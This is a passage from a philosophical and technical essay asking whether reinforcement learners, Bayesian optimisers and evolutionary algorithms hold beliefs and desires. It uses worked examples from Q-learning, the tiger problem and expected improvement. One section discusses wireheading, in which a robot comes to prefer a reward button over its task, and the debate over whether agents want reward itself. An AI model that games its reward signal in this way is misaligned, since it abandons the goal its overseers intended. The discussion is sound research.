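| Second | 0 + 0.5 × [0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0] = 0.225 | 0.5 + 0.5 × [1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0.5] = 0.75 |
| After many trips | Close to 0.9 | Close to 1 |

On the second trip the robot again received no reward for leaving the far square, but the estimate for that move rose to 0.225 because the square it led to had gained value on the first trip. Credit for a reward thus passes back, one step at a time, to the actions that led to it.

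The same rule works on much larger problems if a neural network replaces the table. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) discusses DQN, which used this method to play Atari games at a human level. DQN received the pixels on the screen as its state and the game score as its reward. It observed only the immediate change in the score after a move, not the move's true value, since a move that scores nothing may be essential for reaching the part of the game where the points are.

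### Reward, value, policy and model

Reward seems the obvious candidate for a desire, though a machine trained on a reward may or may not have the goal its designer wrote down. The reward hypothesis, a guiding idea of the field, is about which goals a designer can write down as a reward. It holds that anything we mean by a goal can be thought of as maximising the total of a numerical reward. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) point out that this is true only of preferences that satisfy five axioms. The first axiom requires us to be able to compare every pair of outcomes, which rules out goals that involve incomparable values, as happiness and justice may be.

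The reward comes from outside the agent, as Ashton and Franklin noted, and *The Evaluative Mind* (Haas, 2023) describes it as the researcher's way of communicating what the agent should achieve. Butlin's *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience* points out that the reward comes after a neural network has processed its input and produced an action. The reward then changes the network's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour, so it makes no difference to how the network processed that input. A trained robot can also work without the reward signal. For these reasons, the signal is neither a belief nor a desire of the trained agent, and is more like the engineer's desire written as a number.

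Whether something is outside the agent depends on where one draws the agent's boundary. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) treats this boundary as something to settle before asking whether a system is the source of its own actions. Researchers often count even parts of a robot's body as environment, so the program that computes the reward can run on a chip inside the robot and still count as outside the agent.

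Animals have no engineer to assign them rewards. Haas cites Juechems and Summerfield, who call this the paradox of reward, because the taste of an apple is just a sensation and the animal has to infer its value. De Font Reaulx distinguishes two accounts of reward in animals. It may consist of signals from innate triggers such as food and sex, or of achieving acquired goals such as the well-being of one's children. On either account the reward arises within the animal, so it is a much better candidate for a desire than a number that an engineer's program sends to a robot.

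The value function resembles both a belief and a desire. The robot's estimate of 0.9 for moving forward is like a belief because it is a prediction, and the algorithm changes it to fit the world if experience contradicts it. The estimate is also like a desire because it determines what the robot does, and raising it makes the robot favour moving forward more.

Haas explains the difference between reward and value with a cup of coffee. Drinking the coffee is worthwhile in itself, whereas grinding the beans has value only because it leads to the drinking. She proposes that, for an organism, to desire something is to attribute reward or expected value to it, at a level below conscious thought. Her theory covers wanting something as a means, which Schroeder's reward theory leaves out. If Haas's theory also applied to machines, the 0.9 could be an instrumental desire to move forward.

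However, it would be a desire to act and not a desire for an outcome, because one cannot tell from the number alone which expected events produced it. Butlin makes a related point about DQN, comparing its action values to feelings of motivation because they are the final product of its evaluation. He contrasts them with the value network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. That network evaluates positions the game might reach, and its evaluations influence which moves the program makes. An evaluation of a possible future looks more like a desire for an outcome than a bare preference for pressing a button does.

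Some algorithms learn no values and adjust the policy directly, making actions more likely if they tended to precede high rewards. The resulting policy is a disposition in the philosophers' sense, much like a habit. Information about the corridor and a preference for the kitchen have both shaped it, but no separate part of it corresponds to either. A dispositionalist doesn't require separate parts, but does require a pattern of behaviour, and moving forward on two squares is hardly one.

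A world model comes much closer to a belief. Butlin describes R-Max, an algorithm that fills in two tables as it explores. The first records which state to expect after each action in each state. Its accuracy doesn't depend on what anyone wants, and it would be equally useful for pursuing a different goal. The second records the reward to expect in each state, and it is harder to classify. It is like a belief because it records the rewards the environment gives, but it also functions as a desire because nothing else in the program makes one future better than another.

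### Belief states in partly observed problems

So far the robot's sensors have always identified its square correctly. When sensors can't do this, an agent may keep a belief state, which assigns a probability to each state the world could be in. Kaelbling and colleagues (1998) illustrate this with an agent that faces two closed doors. A tiger is behind one and a large reward is behind the other. The agent can open a door or listen, and what it hears indicates the correct door 85% of the time.

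The agent starts with a probability of 0.5 that the tiger is on the left. When it hears the tiger on the left, it multiplies the probability of each location by the chance of hearing that sound if the tiger were there. It then divides each result by the sum of the results, so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

- After the first sound on the left: (0.85 × 0.5) / (0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5) = 0.85
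- After a second sound on the left: (0.85 × 0.85) / (0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15) ≈ 0.97

If the second sound had come from the right, the probability would have gone back to 0.5. When an agent's actions change its environment, the update also has to account for those changes, but listening doesn't move the tiger.

In this example the agent's reward is 10 for opening the safe door, −100 for opening the tiger's door and −1 for listening. Suppose the agent has only one decision left. If the probability that the tiger is behind the left-hand door is 0.85, opening the right-hand door gives an average reward of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, so listening is better. If the probability is 0.97, the average is about 6.7, so the agent should open the door. With no limit on the number of decisions, the best policy is to keep listening until the agent has heard the tiger two more times on one side than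 on the other.

The belief state functions more like a belief than any other candidate does. It combines new evidence with old, and it is separate from the rewards. If someone changed the rewards to favour finding the tiger, the same 0.97 would lead the agent to open the other door. However, the belief state in the tiger problem does not meet Dretske's requirement that a belief acquire its role through learning, because the designer supplies both the 85% figure and the updating rule. An agent that learnt its own model of the doors and the sounds would avoid this objection, and a functionalist would not raise it.

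The agent could also behave in exactly the same way without storing a probability. Kaelbling and colleagues show that one can often convert the best policy into a "plan graph", a diagram of numbered positions in which each position specifies an action and each observation leads to another position. The agent needs to remember only its current position. In the tiger problem, this amounts to a count of how many more times it has heard the tiger on one side than on the other, which is all it needs from its past observations. Someone watching the agent solve this problem could not tell whether it used a graph or a stored probability. But the graph only suits one set of rewards. If the prize were for finding the tiger, the graph would lead to the wrong actions, while a stored probability would still be correct.

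### With and without a model

An agent is model-free if it learns values or a policy without learning what its actions lead to, and model-based if it learns a world model and uses it to choose actions. The difference becomes clear when the rewards change. Suppose the robot has made enough trips for its two estimates to settle at 0.9 and 1, and then the kitchen stops giving a reward.

On its next trip, the Q-learning robot doesn't change its estimate for the far square when it leaves that square, because its estimate for the near square is still the same as before. It then reaches the kitchen and receives no reward, so the estimate for the near square falls to 0.5. The estimate for the far square doesn't begin to fall until the following trip, when it drops to 0.675. The robot will set off for the kitchen many more times before it unlearns the route.

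A model-based robot needs to change only one entry, the reward for being in the kitchen. When it next searches ahead from the far square, the rewards for every sequence of actions add up to 0, so it has no reason to prefer the kitchen. If an engineer corrected the entry by hand, the robot wouldn't need to make the unrewarded trip first.

The Q-learning robot acts from habit, while the model-based robot has goal-directed control. Haas compares goal-directed control to the way a chess player imagines three moves ahead, considers the many moves that could follow each one, and looks for the best sequence.

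| Condition | Q-learning agent with a table | Agent that searches a learnt model |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking | Yes, its values track future reward | Yes, its model tracks what actions lead to |
| Control | Yes | Yes |
| Decoupling | No, its values suit only one reward | Yes, the model can serve other rewards |
| Revision | Only while it is still learning | Only while it is still learning |
| Motivation | Yes, from states it has learnt about | Yes, from states its model covers |
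| Reward | Partly, its own estimates drive updates but the reward comes from outside | No, observed states and rewards fill its tables |
| Explanatory gain | Little, if the table is small | More, since one model explains behaviour under several goals |

Some philosophers hold that agency requires a model. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) defines an agent by its ability to make counterfactual models of what its actions would bring about. The Q-learning robot seems to fail this test, because it has a value for moving forward but no model of where moving forward leads.

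The line between model-based and model-free algorithms is less sharp than the table suggests. Abel and colleagues complain that their field struggles to define the two terms precisely. A large network trained without an explicit model may also learn to plan internally, as experiments have found. So although the label is reliable for an algorithm that stores what it learns in a small table, it is a poor guide to what a large network has learnt.

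### Butlin's case for minimal agency

Butlin sets the bar for agency lower and asks what separates the simplest agents from things that are not agents at all. He starts from Dretske's theory of action. An output is an action, on this theory, if three conditions hold:

1. Some internal state of the system is correlated with a feature of its environment.
2. The system learns to produce the output when it is in that state.
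3. It learns to do so partly because of the correlation.

For example, a bird that enjoys red pellets learns to peck when its visual system enters the state that indicates red pellets. According to Dretske, thought then governs the bird's pecking, because what the state indicates helps to explain why it causes the pecking.

Butlin objects that the theory is too permissive. AlexNet, an image classifier, was trained by supervised learning, in which the program receives the correct answer after each attempt. Training gave it a pattern of activity that correlates with pictures of pandas and causes the output "panda", and the network kept that connection because of the correlation. AlexNet therefore meets all three conditions, but it seems to pursue no goal.

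Butlin argues that AlexNet lacks any sensitivity to instrumental value. Its answer to one picture has no effect on which picture it sees next, and its training compares each answer only with the correct label. A reinforcement learner's actions change its next input, and its training takes those changes into account. The robot learns to leave the far square, which earns nothing, because it can then reach a square from which it can earn something. Butlin therefore counts a system as an agent if it has learnt to respond selectively to its inputs through a process that is sensitive to how its outputs affect later inputs and that promotes reward over whole episodes.

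Butlin accepts different forms of the process. Q-learning passes credit backwards along a sequence of actions, while R-Max plans ahead using its model. Monte Carlo control is simpler and just averages the total reward that followed each action. Butlin excludes programs that plan with a model supplied by a programmer, since they don't learn. He also generally excludes those that solve "bandit" problems, in which the program repeatedly chooses among options with uncertain payoffs but its choices never change the situation it faces. Language models trained only to predict the next word are excluded as well. That exclusion covers less than it did in 2022, because developers now routinely train language models further with reinforcement learning.

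Butlin applies his test to particular running systems, not to algorithms in the abstract. He counts a robot that has permanently stopped learning as an agent, because its outputs result from the right kind of learning. This answers the worry that a fixed policy has no connection with the reward that shaped it. But it also makes agency depend on a system's past, which some will find hard to accept. According to Butlin, a second robot trained by supervised learning to behave exactly like the first would not be an agent. He also thinks that "swampman", an imaginary perfect replica of an adult human that forms by chance in a swamp, would not be an agent at first.

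One could instead ignore the system's history and ask whether it reasons about what to do when it acts. Butlin replies that this would put DQN in the same class as AlexNet, since neither does much reasoning before it responds. This is a good reply to someone who already agrees that DQN is an agent, but someone who doubts it could accept the result. Butlin also concedes that there is more to say in defence of the learning requirement, which Dennett challenged by asking why evolution or design could not take the place of learning.

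He uses "goal" to mean a standard of success that comes from a system's history, which he explicitly distinguishes from having a goal in mind. The Q-learning robot can have a goal in his sense even if no part of it represents a clean kitchen. So minimal agency does not provide the beliefs and desires that would appear in a disposition explanation.

Butlin (2023) goes further in a later paper, *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, arguing that systems which search forward through a model have a form of agency that can reasonably be called acting for reasons. They represent facts that count in favour of an action, given their goals, and act on those facts. For the model-based robot, one such fact is that moving forward twice leads to the kitchen.

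Dung replies that this describes only goal-directed control. The human brain also represents the likely results of arm movements when it controls them, but a person may be unable to reflect on those calculations, and we wouldn't ordinarily call them the person's reasons. Dung suggests that acting for reasons may require a system to represent its reasons as reasons and to endorse or reject them. If he is right, nothing can act for reasons without some access to its own states. But a disposition explanation doesn't require that access. If the represented route to the kitchen caused the robot to set off, mentioning that route explains the trip, whether or not the robot could have reflected on it.

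### Does the agent want reward?

Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz wrote that, strictly speaking, a robot of this kind aims only to maximise its long-term average reward. *Reward is not the optimization target* argues against this view. If engineers reward a robot for picking up rubbish, the reward strengthens whatever processing led to the pick-up, such as recognising rubbish and moving towards it. Past rewards led the trained robot to seek rubbish, but it need not value reward itself.

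Suppose a technician carries a remote control with a button that sends the robot a reward. If the robot never presses the button during training, no update raises the value of pressing it, and the robot will have no tendency to grab the remote. If it presses the button by chance, Q-learning raises the value of doing so, and with enough further practice the robot may come to prefer the button to the kitchen. Even then, its table would contain only a high number for pressing the button, and nothing that represents reward itself.

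An agent with a rich world model could be different, because its model might include its own reward signal. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* pictures such a system as an agent that acts on its desires and a simple-minded demon that edits those desires to match the reward. Together they maximise reward, but the agent itself wants whatever the demon has made desirable. The agent could come to want the reward signal if it was representing that signal when an unexpected reward arrived.

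The essay argues that other things will usually get the credit before reward does. A child learns early that eating sweets predicts a certain reward. Once the prediction is accurate, there is no error left, so learning stops. If the child later learns that certain brain signals accompany the sweets, that doesn't automatically make the child want the signals. The essay therefore concludes that a weak desire for reward, among many other desires, is more likely than a desire for reward alone.

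Critics think the original thesis is too sweeping. *When is reward ever the optimization target* argues that it fails even for some model-free training, because training can produce a network that itself learns as it runs (meta-learning). Butlin gives the example of algorithm distillation, a method in which a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can link rewards with the observations and actions that came before them and adjust what it does next. Such a network could represent reward and use it to guide its actions, which the corridor robot can't do.

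What a trained agent favours depends on what it represents and on which things happened to occur together during its training. "It only wants reward" is not a safe default answer to the owner's question, because it describes what the learning algorithm promotes.

### What the algorithm can consult about itself

At each step, the plain Q-learning program reads the current state and the values of the actions available there, and chooses an action. It then reads the reward, the next state and the highest action value in that state, and computes the error. It uses the error to change one number, the stored value of the action it chose, and discards the error.

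This involves a small amount of self-monitoring. Shea (2012), in *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational*, argues that such error signals represent something about another representation, which people often consider a sophisticated ability. When the robot first entered the kitchen, the error was 1, which one could read as "that estimate was too low by 1". If Shea is right, even a very simple learner has a state about one of its own states. But the error is not a motive, because the program uses it only to adjust the estimate.

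The program has no record of which reward a value came from or which past trips raised it. The discount factor, a constant in the update rule, makes the robot favour quick rewards, but no state of the robot represents this impatience. After training, the error also disappears. On the far square the robot compares 0.9 for moving forward with 0.81 for staying put, and moves forward. An engineer could add a line of code that prints both numbers. The output would be a genuine report, since it would change if the numbers did, but the owner would learn only that the robot favoured moving forward.

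An agent that searches a model could report more. During the search it holds a predicted sequence (forward, forward, kitchen, reward of 1), and an added line of code could print that too, to show the owner what outcome the robot was heading for. The standard program does not need to keep the sequence after choosing the first action.

The belief-state agent has a kind of access to its own beliefs, because the original problem is recast as one whose states are the agent's belief states. The agent can therefore weigh up how listening would change its probabilities, and choose to listen for that reason. Kaelbling and colleagues, who set up the problem this way, remark that the agent may seem to earn a reward merely for believing that it is in a good state. This does no harm as long as its model is correct, because its probabilities then match how often it is in such a state. The agent's planning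 thus takes account of what it believes and how sure it is. The calculation also adds up rewards, but nothing in it represents the fact that the agent favours the outcomes that earn them.

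## Bayesian optimisation: an explicit estimate and a rule for choosing

The agent in the tiger problem stored how sure it was as a probability and used that number to decide what to do. Bayesian optimisation also tracks its uncertainty, and uses it to search for the best setting when nobody knows the formula that links settings to results. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (Frazier, 2018) describes the typical case as having at most about 20 quantities to adjust. At most a few hundred tests are possible, because each one takes hours, uses up expensive materials or needs a human volunteer who will tolerate only a limited number. Engineers have designed systems this way since the 1960s, and researchers now use the method to tune neural networks and choose laboratory experiments.

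Suppose an engineer wants the best brush speed for the cleaning robot. Slow brushes leave dirt behind and fast ones scatter it. To find out how good a speed is, she has to spread a standard mess over a test floor, run the robot and measure how clean the floor is afterwards. Bayesian optimisation would proceed as follows:

1. Test a few speeds, often picked at random.
2. Fit a surrogate model to the results so far. This is a probabilistic model of the result to expect at every speed, including untested ones.
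3. Use an acquisition function to score each speed by how worthwhile it would be to test next.
4. Test the speed with the highest score, add the result to the data and return to step 2.

When the budget runs out, the program usually recommends the best speed it has tested. *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (Yu, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) describes the surrogate as a "state of belief" about the system under study.

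### How the surrogate forms its estimates

The most common surrogate is a Gaussian process. Before any tests, it gives every speed a bell curve of possible results, with a mean and a standard deviation. It also has a kernel, a formula for how closely the results at any two speeds should go together. Speeds near each other usually have a high correlation, so a test at one of them says a lot about the other. After some tests, the estimate for a speed x has this mean and variance:

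μ(x) = m(x) + k(x, X) [K + σ²I]⁻¹ (y − m)

s²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x, X) [K + σ²I]⁻¹ k(X, x)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| X, y | The speeds tested so far and their results |
| m(x), m | The mean expected before any tests, at x and at the tested speeds |
| k(x, x) | The variance at x before any tests |
| k(x, X), k(X, x) | The covariances between x and each tested speed, as a row and as a column |
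| K | The covariances between every pair of tested speeds |
| σ² | The variance of the random noise in a test |
| I | The identity matrix, which adds the noise to each test separately |
| μ(x), s(x) | The new mean and standard deviation at x |

With one noise-free test, the formulas simplify. The mean at x moves towards the result by a fraction equal to ρ, the correlation between x and the tested speed, and the standard deviation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ²). Suppose the program starts with a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.30 everywhere, and the first test gives 0.58. At a nearby speed with a correlation of 0.9, the mean rises to 0.50 + 0.9 × 0.08 ≈ 0.57 and the standard deviation falls to about 0.13. At a distant speed with a correlation of 0, both numbers stay the same.

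These estimates behave much like beliefs. They combine new evidence with old, they guide what happens next, and the same estimates can serve different purposes. However, like the belief state in the tiger problem, they have this role because a designer supplied the updating rule. This is less true of newer surrogates. *Human-in-the-Loop Meta Bayesian Optimization for Fusion Energy and Scientific Applications* (Luna Gutierrez, Ghorbanpour and colleagues, 2026) replaces the Gaussian process with a neural network that learns from related tasks how to predict from a few results.

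### One choice, step by step

The most widely used acquisition function is expected improvement. Frazier derives it from a thought experiment in which only one test remains and the engineer must then settle for the best speed tested. If the last test beats the best result so far, she gains the difference. If it doesn't, she gains nothing, but she also loses nothing, because she can keep the old speed. Expected improvement is the average gain over all the results that the surrogate considers possible:

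EI(x) = (μ(x) − f\*) × Φ(z) + s(x) × φ(z), where z = (μ(x) − f\*) / s(x)

Here f\* is the best result so far, Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z.

Suppose that after several tests the best result is still 0.58, and the program is comparing two untested speeds. Speed A is close to speeds it has tested, and its predicted result has a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.05. Speed B is far from all of them, so its predicted result still has the original mean of 0.50 and standard deviation of 0.30.

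- Speed A: z = 0.02 / 0.05 = 0.4, so EI = 0.02 × 0.655 + 0.05 × 0.368 ≈ 0.03
- Speed B: z = −0.08 / 0.30 ≈ −0.27, so EI = −0.08 × 0.395 + 0.30 × 0.385 ≈ 0.08

The program tests B, although it predicts that A will do better. B will probably do poorly, but it could beat 0.58 by a wide margin, whereas A is very unlikely to.

### Reading the reason from the numbers

"It tried B because it was unsure about B" is a true explanation of this choice, and an intervention confirms it. If the engineer changes B's standard deviation to 0.05 and nothing else, B's expected improvement drops to about 0.001 and the program tests A. The program switches from B to A when B's standard deviation falls below about 0.16.

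The explanation is also easy to obtain. Yu and colleagues give sample code in which one command returns the mean and standard deviation for any setting, and the acquisition function uses the same numbers. One more line of code could print them in a sentence, which would be a genuine report, like the Q-learning robot's printed values.

"It tried B in order to learn about B" would be false, however. Uncertainty about a speed raises its expected improvement only because it leaves room for a very good result, not because the test would provide information. Another acquisition function, entropy search, picks the test expected to most reduce uncertainty about where the best setting lies. Two programs with identical estimates could therefore both test B for different reasons, and the estimates alone would not show which reason applied.

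Premise 5 of the strong version, that these methods have no access to their belief-like states, is weakest for Bayesian optimisation. The method keeps its predictions separate from their uncertainty and uses both in its own processing. Some programs also stop testing once the surrogate's uncertainty is low enough. In a Q-learning robot, by contrast, a value of 0.9 combines predictions about events with the reward attached to those events.

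### The limits of that access

The program uses its uncertainty without representing it as its own. B's numbers can be read as a claim about brushes, that the result at B probably lies between 0.2 and 0.8, or as a claim about the program, that it doesn't know how B will do. Expected improvement needs only the first reading. The knowledge gradient, another acquisition function, comes closer to the second because it concerns the program's own future estimates. It simulates a result at B, works out what all the program's estimates would then be, and calculates how far the highest would rise. It still doesn't check whether the present estimates are reliable.

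The program also can't check its prior, the assumptions it starts with. B's standard deviation of 0.30 comes entirely from the prior, since no test has provided information about B. If the engineer had started with a prior standard deviation of 0.10, the same noise-free results would have given expected improvements of about 0.01 for B and about 0.02 for A, and the program would have tested A. The program's uncertainty about B did cause its choice, but the engineer set that uncertainty through the prior.

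Evidence corrects the prior less than one might expect. The results, y, appear in the formula for the mean but not in the formula for the variance. With a fixed kernel, the program's confidence therefore depends on where it has tested, and even astonishing results would give the same standard deviations as expected ones. In practice, most programs re-estimate the kernel's parameters as results come in, including how quickly results vary from one speed to the next. Frazier describes several ways to do this, but all of them choose parameters for a kernel that someone has already selected. If the brushes rattle badly at one narrow range of speeds and the kernel assumes smooth changes, the program cannot detect that it has the wrong kind of kernel. McInerney (2014), in *Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, argues that models usually capture uncertainty about things we already know we should be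 uncertain about, though he thinks careful modelling can go further.

The objective is just as fixed. If the engineer measures only dirt, the program may recommend a speed at which the machine is unbearably loud, and more tests won't make it take noise into account.

Finally, the program's actions do not change the problem it faces. Testing a brush speed adds to the program's data but does not alter the relation between speed and cleanliness. The method therefore resembles the "bandit" learners that Butlin generally excludes from agency. But excluding them from agency does not rule out that the estimates are beliefs.

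### Desire or decision rule?

The acquisition function looks like the method's desire, since it favours some tests over others and determines what the program does. But the same estimates can lead to different choices under different acquisition functions. The table applies several of these functions to speeds A and B. The upper confidence bound adds β times the standard deviation to the mean, so a larger β favours uncertain speeds more.

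| Acquisition function | Score for A | Score for B | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.60 | 0.50 | A |
| Probability of beating 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.39 | A |
| Expected improvement | 0.03 | 0.08 | B |
| Upper confidence bound, β = 0.2 | 0.61 | 0.56 | A |
| Upper confidence bound, β = 1 | 0.65 | 0.80 | B |

Yu and colleagues derive acquisition functions from a utility, a measure of how good it would be to end up with a given set of results. The acquisition function is the average utility expected from each possible test, given the surrogate. This account supports a more economical description than saying that the program wants something different in each row: the utility is the desire-like part, and the acquisition function combines it with belief. Similarly, if someone wants dinner and thinks a restaurant is open, her inclination to walk there comes from that desire and belief and is not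 a further basic desire.

The program's behaviour after the test supports this. Once it has tested B without noise, B's expected improvement falls to zero, even if B turns out to be the best speed by far. If the program had wanted B for its own sake, it should still want B after such a good result. The aim that persists from one test to the next is to raise the best result so far.

People also replace acquisition functions freely. HEBO, one of the packages that Yu and colleagues present, lets users choose from a long list, and its default combines three acquisition functions. *Adaptive Acquisition Selection for Bayesian Optimization with Large Language Models* (2026) lets a language model choose the acquisition function during the run. In one example, when 11 tests were left and the run had just found a new best result, the model picked a version of expected improvement and wrote that it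 was crucial to build on the success. The objective stayed the same while the acquisition function changed, which suggests that the acquisition function is a decision rule for pursuing a more lasting aim.

The lasting aim is a desire only in a weak sense, though. It counts as one on the motivational theory of desire, because the program acts in ways that would tend to raise the best result if its estimates were right. It doesn't count as one on Schroeder's reward theory, because good and bad results update the surrogate in the same way. No part of the program represents a clean floor as something worth having, either. HEBO's acquisition functions all favour low numbers, so an engineer who wants high cleanliness has to reverse the sign of her measurements first, and only she knows that the low numbers stand for clean floors.

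A complete disposition explanation of the choice would be that the program was looking for the best result and was unsure about B. The engineer set the objective herself, so Dazeley and colleagues are right that she learns little from the first half. She does learn from the second, because she could not have known that the program was unsure about B without looking inside it.

### Explaining proposals to users

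Several research groups have built tools that turn these numbers into explanations. *Explaining Bayesian Optimization by Shapley Values Facilitates Human-AI Collaboration* (Rodemann, Croppi and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to explaining a motive. Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide a team's winnings fairly among its members according to how much each adds to the various groups they could join. The paper treats the parameters of a proposed test as the team and the test's acquisition score as the winnings. For scores that add or subtract a mean and a standard deviation, the paper's tool, ShapleyBO, also splits each parameter's share into those two parts. If the robot had adjustable suction as well as brushes, ShapleyBO could show that the program chose the suction because it expected good results and the brush speed because it was uncertain about the results.

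They tested it on the settings of a robotic suit that supports the wearer's back during lifting, using preference data from 15 people. The "human" partner in the simulation was a second optimiser with 90 data points of its own, and it could overrule a proposal if the proposal's Shapley values conflicted with the partner's prior knowledge. On all 15 people's data, this team did better than the optimiser alone, the partner alone and two teams that decided when to intervene in other ways, and the improvement was significant for 10. When Rodemann and colleagues drastically cut the partner's prior knowledge, every team did worse than the optimiser alone. The experiment shows that the explanations contain useful information, but not that a person would understand them.

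In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do*, Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues (2025) asked 213 participants to adjust a simulated egg cooker until it produced a perfect soft-boiled egg. An optimiser recommended settings that were slightly wrong, and participants had five attempts to correct them. Each participant cooked three eggs with the recommendation alone, then three more with an added explanation, which was a bar chart, a rule or a written text. The share of perfect eggs rose from 29% to 54%, and the format made no significant difference.

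Two features of the design make the rise hard to interpret. Everyone cooked without explanations first, so practice may account for part of it, although the researchers varied the eggs to prevent this. The explanations also listed which settings to change and gave a range for each, and for the ostrich egg the correct value was at one end of every range. Participants could therefore have improved by following this advice, without learning why the optimiser had recommended its settings.

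The most recent system, by Luna Gutierrez and colleagues, shows experts explanations during the search. The experts were physicists who shape laser pulses to compress and heat pellets of fusion fuel. At each step, the program proposes one test based on the data alone and another that also uses the physicists' earlier preferences. For both, it shows the predicted energy yield, the uncertainty, the acquisition score and how much each of the five pulse parameters contributed. The physicists checked whether those contributions matched the known physics and then chose a test. The system found the best pulse in 4 tests, compared with 9 for the other methods, but the tests ran on a simulator, and no comparison isolated the effect of the explanations. *Comparative Explanations* (2025) also leaves the choice to a person and explains why she should select one candidate over another.

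Sometimes part of a proposal has no reason behind it. Daulton, Eriksson and colleagues (2026) observe in *BONSAI* that standard Bayesian optimisation often pushes a parameter to the edge of its range even when it has almost no effect. If an engineer asks why the robot's water flow is at its maximum, the setting may be an accident of the search. BONSAI resets one parameter at a time to its usual value, as long as the acquisition score hardly falls. The changes that remain matter to the score, so it makes sense to ask why they were made. BONSAI took about 1.5 times as long as standard Bayesian optimisation to produce each proposal.

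### When the surrogate is wrong

All these explanations describe the surrogate, and they can correctly explain a choice even when the surrogate is wrong about the world. If someone goes to the fridge because she wrongly believes there is beer in it, her belief still explains the trip. In the same way, "it skipped B because it was nearly sure that B was no better" can be the true reason for a choice even if B was the best speed. But the explanation can mislead an engineer who takes it as information about brushes.

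Tests of explanation quality can hide this difference. *Explainable Bayesian Optimization* (Chakraborty, Wirth and Seifert, 2024) turns a surrogate into a short list of if-then rules, each giving ranges for the parameters and the range of results to expect. It scores a rule by how often the surrogate's predictions fall within the rule's range of results. When the method was used to explain the tuning of neural networks, the rules scored between 81% and 100%, but true results were impractical to collect, so a rule could score 100% while repeating the surrogate's mistakes. On five mathematical test functions, where true values are easy to compute, the rules scored at least 98% against those too. However, those functions have only two parameters, and the method assumes that the surrogate is already a good approximation.

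Reporting the surrogate's uncertainty helps only in part. Rodemann and colleagues point out that the standard deviation covers uncertainty from having few data, but not uncertainty about whether the model is right. They estimate some of the model uncertainty by running the Gaussian process with a range of prior means and measuring how much the predictions vary. This method works only for problems with a single parameter, and it still misses errors in the kernel. A program with the wrong kernel could therefore accurately report that it is almost certain about B, even though that certainty is unjustified.

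A person with independent knowledge may catch errors that the program can't detect. For example, physicists can reject a proposal if the surrogate attributes most of the energy yield to a parameter they know to be unimportant. Luna Gutierrez and colleagues designed their display for this purpose. They made their simulated tests harder by changing the physics between the surrogate's training tasks and the task it had to solve. After one result from the new task, the surrogate's predictions still relied heavily on the training tasks, but after three they closely matched the new task. An explanation given early in the search, when experts have the fewest results to check it against, may therefore mostly describe what the surrogate learned in training.

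## Evolutionary algorithms: populations and fitness

A plain evolutionary algorithm makes no predictions and works only from the scores of candidates it has tested, whereas Bayesian optimisation predicts a result for every setting, including those it has never tried. Before asking whether an evolutionary algorithm has beliefs or desires, we first have to specify whether we mean the algorithm itself, the population or a single candidate, because these are very different things.

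### One round of selection

Suppose the cleaning robot has four optional features: a side brush, extra suction, slow driving and a second pass over each room. The engineer writes each combination as four digits, with 1 for on and 0 for off, so 1100 means the side brush and extra suction only. She could easily test all 16 combinations, but with 40 features there would be more than a trillion. A genetic algorithm, the classic kind of evolutionary algorithm, would search them like this:

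1. Create a population of random candidates.
2. Score each one with the fitness function, here the share of dirt the robot removes from a test floor.
3. Select the best candidates as parents.
4. Make offspring by crossover, which joins part of one parent to part of another, and by mutation, which flips a digit at random.
5. Score the offspring, choose the next population and go back to step 3.

| Candidate | Fitness | Selected as a parent |
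|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 0.70 | Yes |
| 1010 | 0.60 | Yes |
| 0100 | 0.40 | No |
| 0011 | 0.30 | No |

Joining the first half of 1100 to the second half of 1010 gives 1110, and a mutation might then change the last digit to 1. Neither step depends on whether the change is likely to help, since the algorithm uses fitness only for selection.

The algorithm also discards much of what it has tested. Krejca and Witt (2018) point out in *Theory of Estimation-of-Distribution Algorithms* that classical evolutionary algorithms store only a population. Once 0011 has dropped out of the population, the program has no record of its poor result, which a Gaussian process would have kept, and may generate and test 0011 again ten rounds later.

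### Who would the believer be?

The algorithm as a whole is one candidate for having beliefs and desires. Joyce (2016), in *Optimisation and Bayesian Optimality*, proved that every optimisation algorithm behaves exactly as if it had a prior over the problems it might be given and chose each test using some cost function. This includes genetic algorithms, even though their code may contain no explicit belief about the problem. Joyce argues that knowing an optimiser's prior is central to understanding it, and the prior indicates which problems the algorithm suits.

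But the theorem makes such beliefs very easy to ascribe. Joyce also shows that the same behaviour fits different aims. If one prior makes an algorithm's tests look like attempts to hit the best point immediately, another makes the same tests look like attempts to learn where that point is. Since the genetic algorithm stores neither prior, the engineer can't change one and see the behaviour change, as she could with the standard deviation of speed B. The algorithm therefore fails the control condition for a belief-like state. A follower of Dennett might still accept the ascription if it predicted well, but would have to choose between the aims.

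The population is more promising because the program stores it and changes it in response to results. A single candidate may be more promising still if it acts. The string 1100 is only a setting, but an evolutionary algorithm can also breed the program that drives the robot. *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) makes a similar distinction in evolutionary game theory. In some models, the players infer an opponent's strategy by Bayesian reasoning, and selection acts on the players as usual. In others, the equation for the whole population has the form of a Bayesian update, whatever the players do.

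### Selection as Bayesian updating

That equation is the best argument for treating a population as a believer, and it takes only a few steps to derive. Suppose a population of N candidates contains several types. Type i makes up a share xᵢ of it, and each member of type i leaves wᵢ copies, its fitness. The next generation then contains N × xᵢ × wᵢ members of type i. The whole generation has N × w̄ members, where w̄ is the mean fitness, the sum of xₖ × wₖ over all types k. Dividing one by the other gives the new share:

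xᵢ′ = xᵢ × wᵢ / w̄

Biologists call this the replicator equation. Bayes' theorem, the rule that the agent in the tiger problem used to update its belief state, has the same form for a hypothesis Hᵢ and evidence E:

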